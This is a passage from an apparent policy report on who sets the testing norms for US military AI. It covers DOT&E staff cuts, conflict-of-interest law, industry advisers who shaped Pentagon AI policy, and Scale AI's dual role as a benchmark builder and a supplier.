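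| Software pathway | Only if an official treats it as major or the Director designates it | Not by default | Probably, if there is an operational test | Yes, on ordinary contracts |
| Other transaction | Depends on the programme it serves | Depends on the programme it serves | Probably, if there is an operational test | Not automatically |

The table shows what the law requires. Pentagon policy can go further, and the armed services have their own operational test agencies, which can test a middle-tier system without an order from DOT&E. An agreement can also include conflict-of-interest terms the law does not require. But a service in a hurry can decide against all of these.

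GAO has asked Congress whether the law should explicitly require DOT&E to oversee middle-tier programmes and others outside the major class, such as classified ones. An argument against this is that Congress created the pathways because the ordinary process was slow, and applying every clause of section 4171 to a small software trial would defeat that purpose. A rule based on a system's function would avoid some of this difficulty. It could cover software that selects targets but not software that orders spare parts, whichever route the Pentagon used to buy them.

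### Conflict-of-interest rules in ordinary contracts

Separate rules on organisational conflicts of interest apply to federal contracts generally, including those for AI. Lawyers sort these conflicts into three classes, following a 1995 GAO ruling on a disputed contract award.

A firm has a "biased ground rules" conflict when its work under one contract helps set the terms of a competition it might enter. If the maker of the detector wrote the army's specification for detectors, for example, it could favour clear-weather performance. "Impaired objectivity" arises when a firm's paid work requires it to judge its own products or those of a related company, as when the army hires the maker to score a group of detectors that includes its own. "Unequal access to information" arises when a firm has seen non-public material while working for the government and could use it to win a later contract.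 A company that managed the army's held-out test images and then entered a detector tuned on them would have this advantage, and would also make the test invalid.

Government contracting officers are supposed to look for these conflicts before they award a contract, and to avoid, neutralise or mitigate them. They can bar the firm from the later competition, have someone else do the evaluation, or wall off the staff who saw the sensitive material. Senior officials can also waive the rules in the government's interest.

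The rules are weaker for evaluation norms than they first appear, for two reasons. First, the long-standing text on specifications exempted companies that, "acting as industry representatives", help an agency prepare specifications under government supervision, which describes a good deal of committee work. Second, the rules apply through contracts, and an engineer who comments on a draft testing guide without payment, or sits on a standards panel, may have no contract under which an official could impose a restriction.

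The wording of these rules has been changing. In December 2022 Congress told regulators to define organisational conflicts more clearly and supply examples, and they proposed new text in January 2025. That April a presidential order launched a rewrite of the whole procurement regulation, to keep only what statutes require or sound purchasing needs. Agencies began using shortened text before the formal rulemaking. Regulators may shorten or move the conflict rules, but they cannot lawfully drop the subject while Congress's 2022 instruction stands. The three classes also rest on decades of GAO and court decisions, which remain even if regulators delete the text describing them. But the rewrite could remove detailed guidance, which an overworked contracting officer probably relies on more than case law.

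### Who is left to enforce the rules

The law gives DOT&E's Director some protection from pressure. Under the U.S. Code's *Director of Operational Test and Evaluation*, the President appoints the Director with the Senate's consent and "without regard to political affiliation". The statute does not set the size of the Director's staff.

On 27 May 2025 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered the office to drop every function that statute did not require and to cut its staff to 30 civilians and 15 military personnel. His memo, *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (Department of Defense, 2025), put all the office's senior executives on leave and placed a Navy testing official in charge. It cited an internal review that found redundant work, and it projected savings of more than $300 million a year.

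#### Reconciling the staff counts

Published figures for the cut differ because they are counts of different things. Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross, citing GAO, wrote to Hegseth that civilian posts fell from 126 to 30 (Office of Senator Warren, 2026). GAO's own table of the posts by unit adds up to 89 in May 2025, 30 in June 2025 and 45 in January 2026. A defence official gave DefenseScoop a third starting figure of 94 people, 82 of them civilians.

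| Source | Before the order | After the order | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office of Senator Warren, citing GAO | 126 | 30 | Authorised civilian posts, filled or empty |
| Breaking Defense, citing GAO | 106 | 30 | Filled civilian posts before; authorised posts after |
| GAO's table by unit | 89 | 30, then 45 | Authorised civilian posts in the listed units |
| DefenseScoop, citing an official | 94 | 45 ordered | Civilian and military staff together |

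Twenty of the 126 posts were empty, which explains the difference between 126 and 106. GAO's table does not explain the 37-post difference between 126 and 89. Some of those 37 posts may have belonged to units that the reorganisation abolished, since Military Times reports that two directorates disappeared, but that is a guess. The number 45 appears in both the order and GAO's table by coincidence. The order's figure combines 30 civilians and 15 military staff, while GAO's counts only civilian posts, after a partial recovery.

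The size of the cut depends on which figures are compared. Going from 126 to 30 is a cut of 76%, while going from 94 to 45 is a cut of 52%. Every series shows that the order reduced the office's civilian posts to 30. The best short summary is that authorised civilian posts fell from 126 to 30 and had risen to 45 by January 2026.

#### What the office lost

One of the two closed directorates had covered space and missile defence, and the other strategic initiatives, policy and "emerging technologies". The second title suggests that DOT&E lost expertise relevant to AI, though the specific gaps its staff described to GAO were in electronic warfare. The office also lost its senior executive deputies, who had ranked roughly level with two-star generals when they argued with the services. Junior officials took on the deputies' roles alongside their existing jobs.

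Hegseth's memo, which was meant to remove duplication, also gave officials seven days to end all contractor support, and let the office ask for some of it back after 60 days. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’* (2025) put the number of contract staff at between 100 and 200. Many of these contractors did not sell weapons. One was the non-profit Institute for Defense Analyses, which keeps test data that DOT&E's staff needed to check makers' claims about their products. When the institute had to stop work, the staff lost access to that data for about two months, according to GAO. The institute told CBS News that it had decided to shrink its workforce.

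The oversight list also shrank in 2025, from 265 programmes to 173, after staying between 237 and 266 since fiscal 2021. (Breaking Defense took 173 as the starting figure, but GAO's table shows that it was the total after the removals.) Some removals were routine, but DOT&E dropped other programmes because it decided that it no longer needed to oversee them. An office with a third of its former staff has an obvious reason to decide that. Nobody has published a breakdown of how many removals were of each kind.

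DOT&E took its annual reports off its website in 2026, so the public can now see less of what remains. The Director must also use these reports to describe any waivers for hired advisers under clause (e)(2). Warren and Norcross argue that the law requires an unclassified version for Congress and that Congress always intended the public to have it. The law does require the unclassified version, but their second point is a claim about intent, and the Pentagon could comply with the letter of the law by sending the reports only to Congress.

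None of this evidence shows that bad weapons have reached troops. Former officials told Defense One that the order might lower the quality of the office's second opinions without affecting safety (*Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon’s testing-oversight office*, 2025). GAO found that the reorganisation had streamlined some processes. It warned of the risk of "undocumented" shortfalls but reported no confirmed case of a fielded system with a flaw that DOT&E had missed because of the cuts. Such a case would be hard to find, since fewer testers means fewer people to document it.

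#### The responsible-AI office

DOT&E oversees the testing of all kinds of weapons, while the CDAO's responsible-AI division deals only with AI. According to GAO's October 2026 review, the CDAO moved down the hierarchy in August 2025, from reporting to the deputy defence secretary to reporting to an under secretary.

CDAO officials told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the seven vacancies among the division's ten posts during the restructuring. According to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a news site's summary of the review, the council that coordinates responsible AI across the Pentagon did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025 because officials were busy with other work, including a toolkit for generative AI. The council still had no charter. Of the 64 tasks in the department's 2022 plan for responsible AI, 29 were unfinished in April 2026. The Pentagon accepted both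 of GAO's recommendations, to give the council a charter and to deal with the staffing problem.

In its reply to GAO's survey, the Air Force said that its industry partners' proprietary models lacked transparency about their data, algorithms or characteristics. A tester in that position has to rely on what the vendor chooses to disclose, regardless of who sets the criteria under section 4171. GAO surveyed only ten parts of the department, each about a single use of AI, so the reply cannot show how common the problem is. Nine of the ten had created oversight bodies in their guidance or taken steps to do so.

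### The Barrier Removal Board

The January 2026 AI strategy, which set the 30-day target for deploying new commercial models, also created a Barrier Removal Board that can waive non-statutory requirements. The strategy lists testing and certification among the barriers to remove, along with data sharing, permission to run software on military networks, contracting and hiring.

The Pentagon's main reason is speed. A model that waits six months for approval may be out of date when it arrives, and soldiers use something worse in the meantime. Hegseth made the general argument in November 2025: "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." The CDAO similarly says it takes "calculated risks" to get private-sector AI into service. Delay does real harm, but testing offices rarely have to count it because nobody holds a hearing when a useful tool arrives late.

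The second reason is duplication, and the Pentagon has a good case here. When the Navy repeats work that the Air Force has already done on the same engine-fault model, the second evaluation may add little. A board with power over all the services could make one accept another's evidence. The third reason is cost. Evaluators, ranges and test data are expensive, and the money could buy equipment. This argument applies to both the board and the DOT&E order, although the projected $300 million in savings is for the order alone.

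The speed argument is weaker for AI than for trucks. "Acquisition risk" normally means the risk that a purchase will turn out late, overpriced or disappointing. But when a model fails unpredictably in ordinary cases, skipping the test turns acquisition risk into operational risk for the unit that uses the model.

The board cannot waive section 4171, because it is a statute, but most of the rules written specifically for AI are not statutory. The requirement for held-out test data comes from a Pentagon manual, and the advice to study worst-case performance comes from a guidebook. On middle-tier and software-pathway purchases, where section 4171 has little force, these are the main protections against a vendor tuning its model to the test. The board can waive the manual's requirement, though having that power is not evidence that it has done so for any particular system.

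There is also a legal objection about accountability. When the Director waives the ban on conflicted advisers, the law requires a written finding, a review by the inspector general and a mention in the annual report. A department that waives its own manual does not have to do any of this. Congress might learn of the decision only by asking, and a rival vendor or an injured soldier might never learn of it. The board could answer most of this objection by publishing its waivers with reasons, except for anything classified.

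Congress's objections so far have centred on DOT&E. Senator Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, called the 2025 order "reckless and damaging". In the defence act for fiscal 2026, Congress required the defence secretary to request enough money for the Director to carry out the office's legal duties, and to fund support from federally funded research centres. A separate instruction gave the office 60 days to report on how the reorganisation had affected testing, but it had not done so by May 2026. Warren and Norcross want the cuts reversed, and point to an earlier GAO review which found that Pentagon policies largely failed to involve testers early in major and middle-tier programmes. Involving testers from the start might prevent some of the delay that the board is meant to remove.

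Their letter contains 26 numbered requests for information. In one, they ask whether defence industry representatives helped decide which programmes DOT&E dropped from its list and, if so, who took part and what reasons they gave. The letter offers no evidence that any did.

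## How do firms come to write military doctrine and AI policy?

Section 4171 stops a weapon's maker from setting the criteria for its operational test, but it does not stop companies from writing the doctrine on how an army will use what it buys, and companies do write it. In the best-documented American case, which did not involve AI, a military contractor wrote the US Army's manual on using military contractors.

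### The manual on contractors in battle

The private military company Military Professional Resources Inc. (MPRI) worked for the Army's Training and Doctrine Command from 1997 on Field Manual 100-21, *Contractors on the Battlefield*, according to the Center for Public Integrity, an investigative news organisation. MPRI also held two contracts connected with the reconstruction of Iraq, including one for linguists, worth a total of $2.6 million.

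The Army replaced the manual's March 2000 edition on 3 January 2003. Michael Williams, the MPRI employee who was the new edition's main author, told the Center that the Army had supplied some basic guidelines but he had mostly started from "a clean slate". The Army reviewed MPRI's draft, sent back revisions and published the result.

The U.S. Army's *Contractors on the Battlefield* (2003) presents contractors as "force multipliers", because hiring companies for support work frees more soldiers to fight. But it also warns that contractors might refuse to enter dangerous areas, and it describes the Army's oversight of them as "rather convoluted". The title page and preface name only Army organisations, although MPRI mentioned its role in the manual on its own website.

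*Contractors on the Battlefield* left out a rule that sharply restricted the use of contractors in intelligence work. Patrick Henry, an assistant secretary of the Army, had set out the rule in a memo on 26 December 2000. He wrote that tactical intelligence was a job for the government alone, and he kept intelligence at higher levels in government hands because of the risk. The Center for Public Integrity (2004) reported his concerns that foreign interests might buy a contractor and that the Army had much weaker control over contractors than over its own people. He allowed exceptions where a contractor was the only source of the information, analysis or technology. His memo ended by directing that *Contractors on the Battlefield* "should be modified and clarified to reflect these determinations".

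The next edition, two years later, did not include the restriction. The Center found no mention of intelligence gathering or of limits on contractors' roles. The claim about limits is slightly too strong, because the manual leaves restrictions to theatre commanders and generally keeps contractors at levels above the division, though neither provision bans intelligence work.

Williams said such limits belonged in a companion manual for commanders who hire contractors. But MPRI had produced that manual in 1999, before Henry's memo, and nobody had updated it since. Henry had also named the other manual. Williams acknowledged knowing of "some memo or some comment" about future revisions, but said MPRI had received no definite instruction to act on it.

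Major Kevin Inglin, a spokesman for the Army's Training and Doctrine Command, said that to his knowledge memos were not Army policy, although Henry had written that he was barring the work "as a matter of Army policy". An Army spokeswoman said in June 2004 that the ban was still in force. Six days after the Center first asked, Inglin could neither confirm nor deny that his command had received Henry's instruction or passed it to MPRI.

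The omission suited the industry, because a ban on intelligence contracts would take business away from it. But the evidence is at least as consistent with an instruction getting lost between two Army offices as with a company protecting its business. By 2004 contractors were doing sensitive intelligence work in Iraq, and an Army investigation into abuse at Abu Ghraib prison had noted the involvement of civilian contractors there. The record does not show that anyone hired them because the manual lacked Henry's rule. MPRI certainly wrote the manual, but its intent and any resulting harm remain unproven.

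### What the government must do itself

US agencies may not hire companies to perform "inherently governmental functions", meaning work so closely tied to the public interest that government employees must do it. When MPRI was writing, the guidance in force was the Office of Federal Procurement Policy's *Inherently Governmental Functions* (1992), which includes commanding troops, deciding an agency's policy and directing intelligence operations among its examples. Officials must also approve government documents, but companies may usually draft them.

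The reasoning is that an agency can buy knowledge it lacks and still make the decision itself. A contractor may develop options for an official, or work out the details of a decision an official has already made, as long as the official then exercises independent judgement. The guidance made exceptions for testimony to Congress, replies to letters from Congress and responses to government auditors, because having contractors draft these would create an appearance of private influence. MPRI could therefore write the Army's manual on contractors, but not the Army's reply to a GAO audit on the same subject.

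The weak point is official approval. The 1992 guidance told agencies to consider whether a contractor's work was so close to finished that officials could no longer develop alternatives. When a contractor writes a complete manual from scratch, officials are nearly in that position. Reviewers can correct what the manual says, but they will notice a missing rule only if they already know it should be there. TRW's reviewers had a similar problem when they started from signals the company had selected.

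The guidance also told agencies to label contractor-produced documents as such. The Army could argue that a manual it had revised and issued was its own. Dan Guttman, a contracting expert who advised the Center for Public Integrity, said that contractors routinely prepare official documents and that the public is entitled to know about their role and "relevant further interests".

The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *7.503 Policy* (2026) still makes the same distinction between drafting and deciding. Only officials may determine agency policy or approve the evaluation criteria in a contract. Companies may provide "strategy options" for policy and help develop regulations, write statements of work and evaluate another contractor's performance. Under these rules, an AI vendor could draft the Pentagon's guidance on testing AI, as long as an official made the decisions and approved the text.

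Under the Office of Federal Procurement Policy's *Performance of Inherently Governmental and Critical Functions* (2011), support for policy development is "closely associated" with inherently governmental work. Agencies must give special consideration to using their own staff for it, and must supervise any contractor more closely. The required safeguards include limiting the contractor's discretion and addressing conflicts of interest, according to the National Law Review. About 30,000 people sent the office a form letter asking it to reserve all closely associated work for government employees, while about 240 sent a different one warning that the guidance would discourage managers from using the private sector. The office kept "closely associated" work as a separate category. The 2025 rewrite of the procurement rules also kept a section on inherently governmental functions, according to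 a marked-up comparison in the law firm Schwabe's *Part 7* (2025).

These rules leave a large gap in AI policy. The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Subpart 7.5* (2026) exempts services that an agency obtains through advisory committees or personnel appointments. The best-documented routes from the technology industry into military AI policy run through those two channels, which ethics law has to govern instead.

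### The board that wrote the Pentagon's AI principles

In 2018 the defence secretary asked the Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outside advisers, to propose ethical principles for military AI. Inside Defense noted that most of its members were private-sector technology executives. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, chaired the board, and Michael McQuade of Carnegie Mellon University led the discussion on ethics. *Pentagon Board Issues AI Guidelines* (Klare, 2019) reports that the board published its proposal on 31 October 2019, after 15 months of private deliberation and public meetings.

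The board could not impose anything. In *Will the Pentagon adopt these five AI principles?* (2019), a news report reposted by Asymmetric Dialogue, McQuade said that adopting any principles had to be "the responsibility of the secretary of the department". The secretary, Mark Esper, adopted all five in February 2020. The official list was "just about identical" to the proposal, according to GovCIO Media's *Defense Department Officially Adopts AI Ethics Principles*, so a panel made up largely of technology executives had in effect written the top layer of the Pentagon's trust framework.

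A commercial interest is much harder to find in the wording of the U.S. Department of Defense's *DOD Adopts Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence*. The "reliable" principle requires AI to have "explicit, well-defined uses" and to undergo testing throughout its life. The "traceable" principle calls for auditable methods and data sources. Both require more work from vendors, and the second conflicts with the interests of any firm that wants to keep its model secret, like those whose opacity the Air Force later described to GAO.

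The principles place little burden on vendors because they contain no pass mark and do not specify who should do the testing. But ethical principles are nearly always this general, whoever writes them, so their vagueness is weak evidence of industry influence. The board also recommended more investment in standards development, workforce programmes and AI security, according to ANSI (2019), which coordinates American standards. Technology companies could expect to gain from some of that spending, and so could the government.

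### Eric Schmidt's investments

Schmidt also chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised Congress and the President. His fellow commissioners included the chief executives of Oracle and Amazon Web Services, and Microsoft's chief scientific officer. The commission could only make recommendations, but they were influential. It proposed doubling federal spending on AI research and development to $32 billion a year by 2026. The Senate's version of a later defence bill included an extra $75 million for carrying out the commission's recommendations.

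Warren (2022) summarised reporters' findings on Schmidt's finances in a letter to the defence secretary. His venture capital firm, Innovation Endeavors, had invested in Rebellion Defense, which the Air Force selected for up to $950 million in contracts on a battle-management system that uses AI. The firm had also backed Duality Technologies, which won contracts from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, while Schmidt chaired the commission. Five months after his appointment, he personally invested in Beacon, a start-up that uses AI in freight logistics.

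The Pentagon treats members of its advisory committees as "special government employees". They must report their finances and sign a statement disqualifying themselves from "particular matters" that may affect the interests they report. Breaking the criminal conflict-of-interest law is punishable by up to five years in prison.

Federal ethics rules on conflicts of interest apply to a "particular matter", such as a contract or a decision focused on a few identifiable companies. They do not normally cover broad policy that affects a large and varied group. A chair with AI investments could therefore be barred from advising on a contract for Rebellion Defense but remain free to recommend that the government spend billions more on AI, even though that policy would lead to hundreds of purchases.

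The public could not see what Schmidt had declared. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group that sued for the commission's records, reported that his disclosure form was withheld in full and that it ran to 38 pages, when such forms usually run to about a dozen (EPIC, 2021). Schmidt had told the government about his investment in Beacon, but the public did not connect it with his official work until later.

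CNBC investigated the holdings in 2022 and found no indication that he had broken any ethics rule or law (quoted by Slashdot). His spokesperson told CNBC that he had given "full compliance on everything" (report copied by Common Dreams, 2024). A critic at the Project On Government Oversight replied that the chair could have published his full disclosure report or stayed out of AI investments during his tenure (report copied by Newsio).

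In her letter, Warren asks whether the Pentagon had given Schmidt any waivers, or had told any adviser to sell investments or step aside, but she does not establish the answers. She makes a strong case that Schmidt had a conflict of interest and stood to gain from the commission's advice, but she does not identify a recommendation that only his holdings would explain. Doubling research spending would have helped hundreds of companies he had no stake in, and many people with no investments also wanted it.

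### Executives in uniform

In June 2025 the U.S. Army swore in four technology executives as part-time lieutenant colonels in its reserve. The Army's *Army Launches Detachment 201* (2025) named them as Shyam Sankar of Palantir, Andrew Bosworth of Meta, Kevin Weil of OpenAI and Bob McGrew, an adviser at Thinking Machines Lab who formerly worked at OpenAI. Three more executives joined the detachment in June 2026, including the chief technology officer of the internet company Cloudflare. Members keep their civilian careers while advising senior Army leaders.

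The work of Detachment 201 has moved closer to evaluation since the unit began. At first, an Army spokesman told Breaking Defense (2025) that the officers would help with "broader conceptual things like talent management". A year later, the U.S. Army's *Army commissions second cohort of tech executives into Executive Innovation Corps* (2026) credited the first four officers with influencing "foundational strategies for autonomous systems and counter-drone technologies". Such strategies can shape what the Army expects autonomous systems to do, and therefore what later tests measure.

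The officers advise and do not choose vendors. In DefenseScoop's *Army commissions 3 more tech executives into Detachment 201* (2026), an Army spokesman said that members must stay out of any matter that affects their financial interests, file a confidential financial disclosure and take ethics training every year. The spokesman said lawyers also review each task before an officer works on it. The Army's chief technology officer, Alex Miller, said that Sankar could not deal with AI programmes as a reservist but had been very helpful with managing talent.

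Having lawyers review each task is better than asking members to disqualify themselves, if the lawyers understand how a general strategy might help a particular company. Outsiders cannot check whether they do. The disclosure forms are confidential, and when DefenseScoop asked about the unit's work, the Army repeated the short list in its press release. Unless the Army publishes the strategy and a record of who advised on it, outsiders cannot tell whether any sentence in it came from Palantir or Meta.

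Military.com spoke to nearly two dozen people about the unit, including defence analysts, and heard both enthusiasm and worry about executives with a financial stake in companies that sell to the military. The Next Web put those companies' defence contracts in the billions. Asked why the executives could not advise as civilians, Miller said that they wanted to serve and that soldiers respond differently to somebody in uniform who comes to help with their problems. Soldiers probably are more open with an executive who holds military rank, but the rank may also make them slower to challenge the executive's advice.

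### New officials and funded think tanks

Some people from industry take government jobs. Craig Martell, for example, left the ride-hailing company Lyft, where he ran machine learning, to lead the CDAO in 2022. Such an appointee has more power than any board member or reserve adviser, because an official can approve guidance that outsiders may only draft. The ban on contracting out government functions does not apply to appointees, because they are government employees.

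Ethics law limits conflicts of interest among officials who come from industry. Senior officials generally file financial disclosures that the public can obtain, and must keep out of particular matters that affect their own holdings. For about a year, they should also normally avoid matters in which a former employer is a party. Martell's move from Lyft shows how people pass from industry into government, but Lyft was not an arms company, so his appointment is not evidence that a defence vendor used this route to shape a text. Officials who hope to join a vendor later also have a reason to treat it leniently now, and a disclosure of current assets will not reveal that.

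Think tanks have no official authority, but they publish proposals, brief officials and employ people between government jobs. Defence contractors help fund several that write about military AI, including CNAS and CSIS, which both publish lists of donors. These lists don't show whether a donor suggested a topic or saw a draft. A contractor may also prefer to fund scholars who already agree with it, in which case the money helps their arguments reach more people but doesn't change what they argue.

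The Special Competitive Studies Project has an unusually clear link between funder and policy body. Schmidt founded it with two other leaders of the AI commission after the commission finished its work, and a fund named after him and his wife pays for it. EPIC calls the project a "privatized version" of the commission and objects to a blog post in which it called protective AI regulation "virtue signaling". An AI investor was therefore paying for an argument against regulating AI. The writers may well believe the argument, and the post has no binding force. It would count as influence on evaluation norms only if the argument appeared in a Pentagon rule whose drafters had relied on it.

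*Working the Refs*, by the watchdog group Tech Transparency Project, goes further and says Schmidt and his proxies had "a major role" in shaping a law that could benefit his investments. But that law subsidises computer chip production and has nothing to do with how the military tests AI.

### AI tools in the doctrine office

By early 2026, the Army's central doctrine office, the Combined Arms Doctrine Directorate at Fort Leavenworth, Kansas, was training all its writers to use generative AI. They started with the military's own CamoGPT and then moved on to approved versions of Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT, according to Nieberg (2026), in *Your next Army Field Manual might be written with AI*.

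Army doctrine writers mostly use AI tools for modest tasks, such as fixing grammar or rewriting a passage so that a high-school senior could follow it. Their office also built a tool that searches hundreds of texts for historical examples, a job that could once take days. Lieutenant Colonel Scott McMahan, one of the writers, described entering some early thoughts into a tool and getting back three paragraphs, of which the writers used one sentence (Stenson, 2026, *Army doctrine writers embrace AI to speed knowledge to the force*).

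The tools also make mistakes. McMahan told Nieberg that the most common is an invented source, such as a 1994 article by a "Colonel Jones" that does not exist. In another case, a tool based a doctrine test question on an outdated manual, and the person setting the test caught the error only because they knew the subject. The directorate's head, Richard Creed, has promised that people will check every line a model produces.

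Army officers' use of Google or OpenAI software does not mean that those companies are writing Army doctrine. MPRI's employee decided what to put in a manual and what to leave out. A company whose software shortens a sentence does not make those decisions, and usually will not know that the sentence exists. The Army officer chooses the question, accepts or rejects the answer and takes the draft to experts for checking.

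The distinction is less clear when the tool selects material. McMahan also gives it 10, 20 or 30 reports from exercises and asks what they have in common, then has it search existing manuals for matching ideas. The software then affects which lessons the writer notices. If it skipped reports of an AI system failing, checking every line it produced would not reveal the omission, just as the Army's review did not put Henry's rule into the 2003 manual. There is no sign that any tool has done this, but DefenseScoop's *Army says it’s using AI to help produce doctrine* (2026) found it unclear which data the tools were drawing on, which makes such an omission hard to detect.

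The Army could cheaply compare which failures two companies' models and an officer working without AI pick out from the same 30 reports. Ideally, it would start before the directorate finishes its next project, a purpose-made tool for all Army doctrine writers that it is planning with industry partners. Stenson reports that the tool should be especially useful at the Army's specialist schools, where doctrine writers are often short of colleagues and time. However, those writers will also have the least time to check for what the tool has left out.

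## Who writes the tests for military language models?

The commercial language models that Army doctrine writers use are now available across the Pentagon. At the end of August 2026, the department added Grok and ChatGPT to a portal that already offered Gemini (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). The Pentagon's manual on operational testing of AI does not cover generative models, so much of the evidence about them comes from benchmarks.

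Few benchmarks deal with military work. According to CSIS's *The Pentagon’s AI Problem Isn’t Algorithms, It’s Evaluation*, benchmarking studies of language models rose from 54 in 2022 to 8,208 in 2025, but only about 2% concerned defence, and most of those were about cyberattacks or biosecurity. CSIS searched a public library of preprints, so its count leaves out any tests that armed forces and their suppliers keep private.

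### How a benchmark is built

Suppose an army wants a chatbot to summarise after-action reports, in which units record what went right and wrong. To test a model for this job, someone has to choose the tasks, write reference answers, decide how to grade replies, keep the questions secret and set a pass mark. A seller can influence each of these steps.

The choice of tasks determines which strengths count. If all the reports in a test are short and tidy, a model that loses track of long ones will still do well. A vendor will probably suggest the tasks its existing customers give its product, and those are likely to be the ones the product does best. *Test and Evaluation of Large Language Models to Support Informed Government Acquisition* (Chandrasekaran, Mayer and Frase, 2025) explains that testers can use a published dataset or write their own. They also have to word the prompts, and the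 wording changes how a model behaves.

Reference answers are easy to write for questions of fact, such as the range of a howitzer. They are harder to write for summaries, because two competent officers summarising the same report will leave out different things. If a vendor's staff or software writes the reference summary, models that leave out the same things as that summary will score higher.

A computer can grade multiple-choice answers instantly. Grading free-text answers requires either human experts, who are expensive, or a second language model, which is cheap but has biases. The score also depends on how partly right answers are counted. Suppose a grader finds 60 answers right, 30 partly right and 10 wrong. The model scores 75% if partly right answers earn half a mark and 60% if they earn nothing, so with a pass mark of 70%, it passes only under the first rule.

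Developers train language models on much of the public internet, so a published test may end up in the training data. Benchmark writers therefore keep their questions secret, but this also stops outsiders from checking whether the questions are fair. If a seller holds the secret questions, it alone could tune its model to them, and the buyer might not be able to tell. Chandrasekaran and colleagues describe how a government team that builds its own model can inspect the training data and test throughout development, while an agency buying an off-the-shelf model may see none of the training data and get only one acceptance test.

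The buyer should set the pass mark, because it knows what harm a bad summary would do. When a benchmark has no pass mark, people tend to compare models with each other instead. They then treat a model as good enough if it matches the market leader, although the market leader may also be unfit for the job.

### Scale AI as tester and supplier

Scale AI, a San Francisco company, became known for labelling the data other companies use to train their models. In February 2024 the CDAO hired it for one year to produce a framework and benchmarks for testing language models, according to DefenseScoop's *Scale AI to set the Pentagon’s path for testing*. The announcement did not give a price (Demarest, 2024).

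Scale planned to have military staff help write pairs of prompts and answers. Layers of reviewers would check that each answer was as good as the military would expect from one of its own people. Scale would hold these pairs out as test data, run existing models on them, and write "model cards", short documents describing what each model is good for and how testers measured it. Officials wanted to automate as much as possible to get a quick first reading on each new model. They hoped models would eventually alert the CDAO when they went outside the subjects Scale had tested them on.

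Using military staff was a safeguard because it limited Scale AI's control over the reference answers. But Scale supplied most of the rest. It would build the benchmarks into its own testing platform. It had already published its testing method in 2023, and in its press release it described the deal as the department's "adoption" of that method.

Much less is public about what Scale delivered. The 2024 announcements describe what the company planned to make, but do not give the number of test questions or any model's score. Scale's statement about its much larger 2026 deal does not mention the testing framework. The department lacks "standardized, enforceable AI safety benchmarks", according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking*. Officials may still be using Scale's tests on classified networks, but if the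 federation is right, vendors do not have to pass them.

#### What else Scale sells to the Pentagon

Scale was already a supplier when the CDAO hired it as a tester. In 2022 the Joint AI Center, which the CDAO later absorbed, gave Scale an agreement worth nearly $250 million to provide the company's technology to federal agencies, as Demarest reported. In March 2025 the Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the Pentagon, gave Scale a prototype contract for Thunderforge, a project to use AI agents in military planning.

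Two larger deals followed that year, according to Collins (2025). In August the Army awarded Scale a $99.5 million contract for AI research and development. In September the CDAO signed a five-year, $100 million other transaction agreement that includes Donovan, Scale's platform for building AI agents that help intelligence analysts and mission operators sift through large amounts of data.

In May 2026 the CDAO raised the limit on that agreement to $500 million (*DOD grows Scale AI agreement to $500M*, Washington Technology, 2026). *Meta-Backed Scale AI Wins $500 Million Defense Department Deal* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) called it a $500 million contract, but the figure is a ceiling, and Scale itself gave it as the "total potential value". Any part of the department can order any Scale product without a new competition, and the CDAO pays part of the cost (Harris, *Scale AI Expands Pentagon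 AI Partnership to $500 Million*, 2026). The products include a platform for fine-tuning, testing and deploying generative models. The office that paid Scale to write tests therefore now subsidises purchases of Scale's products, and buyers can evaluate a model with tools from the company selling it.

#### Scale's conflicts of interest

Scale's own product, Donovan, relies on language models, so Scale's benchmarks could be used to judge it. Scale also works for the companies whose models it would be grading. In its 2024 press release, Scale listed Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic among the organisations that trust it, and it sells model developers an evaluation service with its own private test sets. If Scale both labels a model's training data and writes its test, the two may reflect the same idea of a good answer, and the model could score well partly because it had learned Scale's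 preferences.

In June 2025 Meta bought 49% of Scale, for $14.3 billion according to Fortune (2025) or about $15 billion according to Axios' *Meta finalizes $15 billion deal for Scale AI stake* (2025). Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, left to work on AI at Meta. Meta's shares carry no votes, so it cannot use them to direct Scale's testing. But Scale now has a reason to judge Meta's models leniently and, as Axios pointed out, Meta's rivals have a reason to keep their data away from Scale.

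Meta's investment probably did not influence the original benchmarks, because the testing contract was due to end about four months before it. But Scale already had an interest in Meta's models by then, having built Defense Llama, a military version of Meta's Llama model, in 2024. The Decoder (2025) linked the investment to Meta's wish for more control over how its models are trained, including for projects like Defense Llama.

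Neither Scale nor the trade press mentioned a conflict-of-interest plan when reporting these deals. This is only weak evidence that no plan exists, since such plans normally stay in the contract file. The procurement rules on conflicts of interest do not apply automatically to the CDAO's 2025 agreement, because it is an "other transaction". A one-page public summary would answer most of the obvious questions, such as whether the department may use Scale's benchmarks to judge Donovan or a Meta model, and who else holds the test questions.

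The case for hiring Scale AI is that it already had testing tools and trained reviewers when the Pentagon was only starting to study generative AI. Scale has a similar arrangement with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a civilian government body, in which the company builds the benchmarks and runs the tests while officials supply subject knowledge and interpret the results. Officials make the final judgment, but the company makes many of the choices that shape it.

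### A benchmark with no right answers

Scale has published much more about a benchmark it made with CSIS. *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds et al., 2025) tested how seven language models would advise governments in international disputes. Three of the researchers worked at CSIS and four at Scale.

The team wrote 400 scenarios, 100 each on escalation, intervention, cooperation and alliances. In one, a government has renounced a border treaty, but its neighbour insists that the border stands. The model must advise the government either to accept the border or to send troops to occupy the disputed area. The researchers produced 66,473 questions by swapping different countries into the scenarios. They then averaged the results by scenario, so that scenarios with hundreds of possible country pairs did not dominate.

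Scale had postdoctoral researchers and advanced PhD students write and review the scenarios. At least two people other than the writer checked each scenario for wording that might push a model towards one answer. All the questions were multiple choice, so the benchmark did not need a judge, although staff sorted some replies by hand when a model added an explanation or refused to choose.

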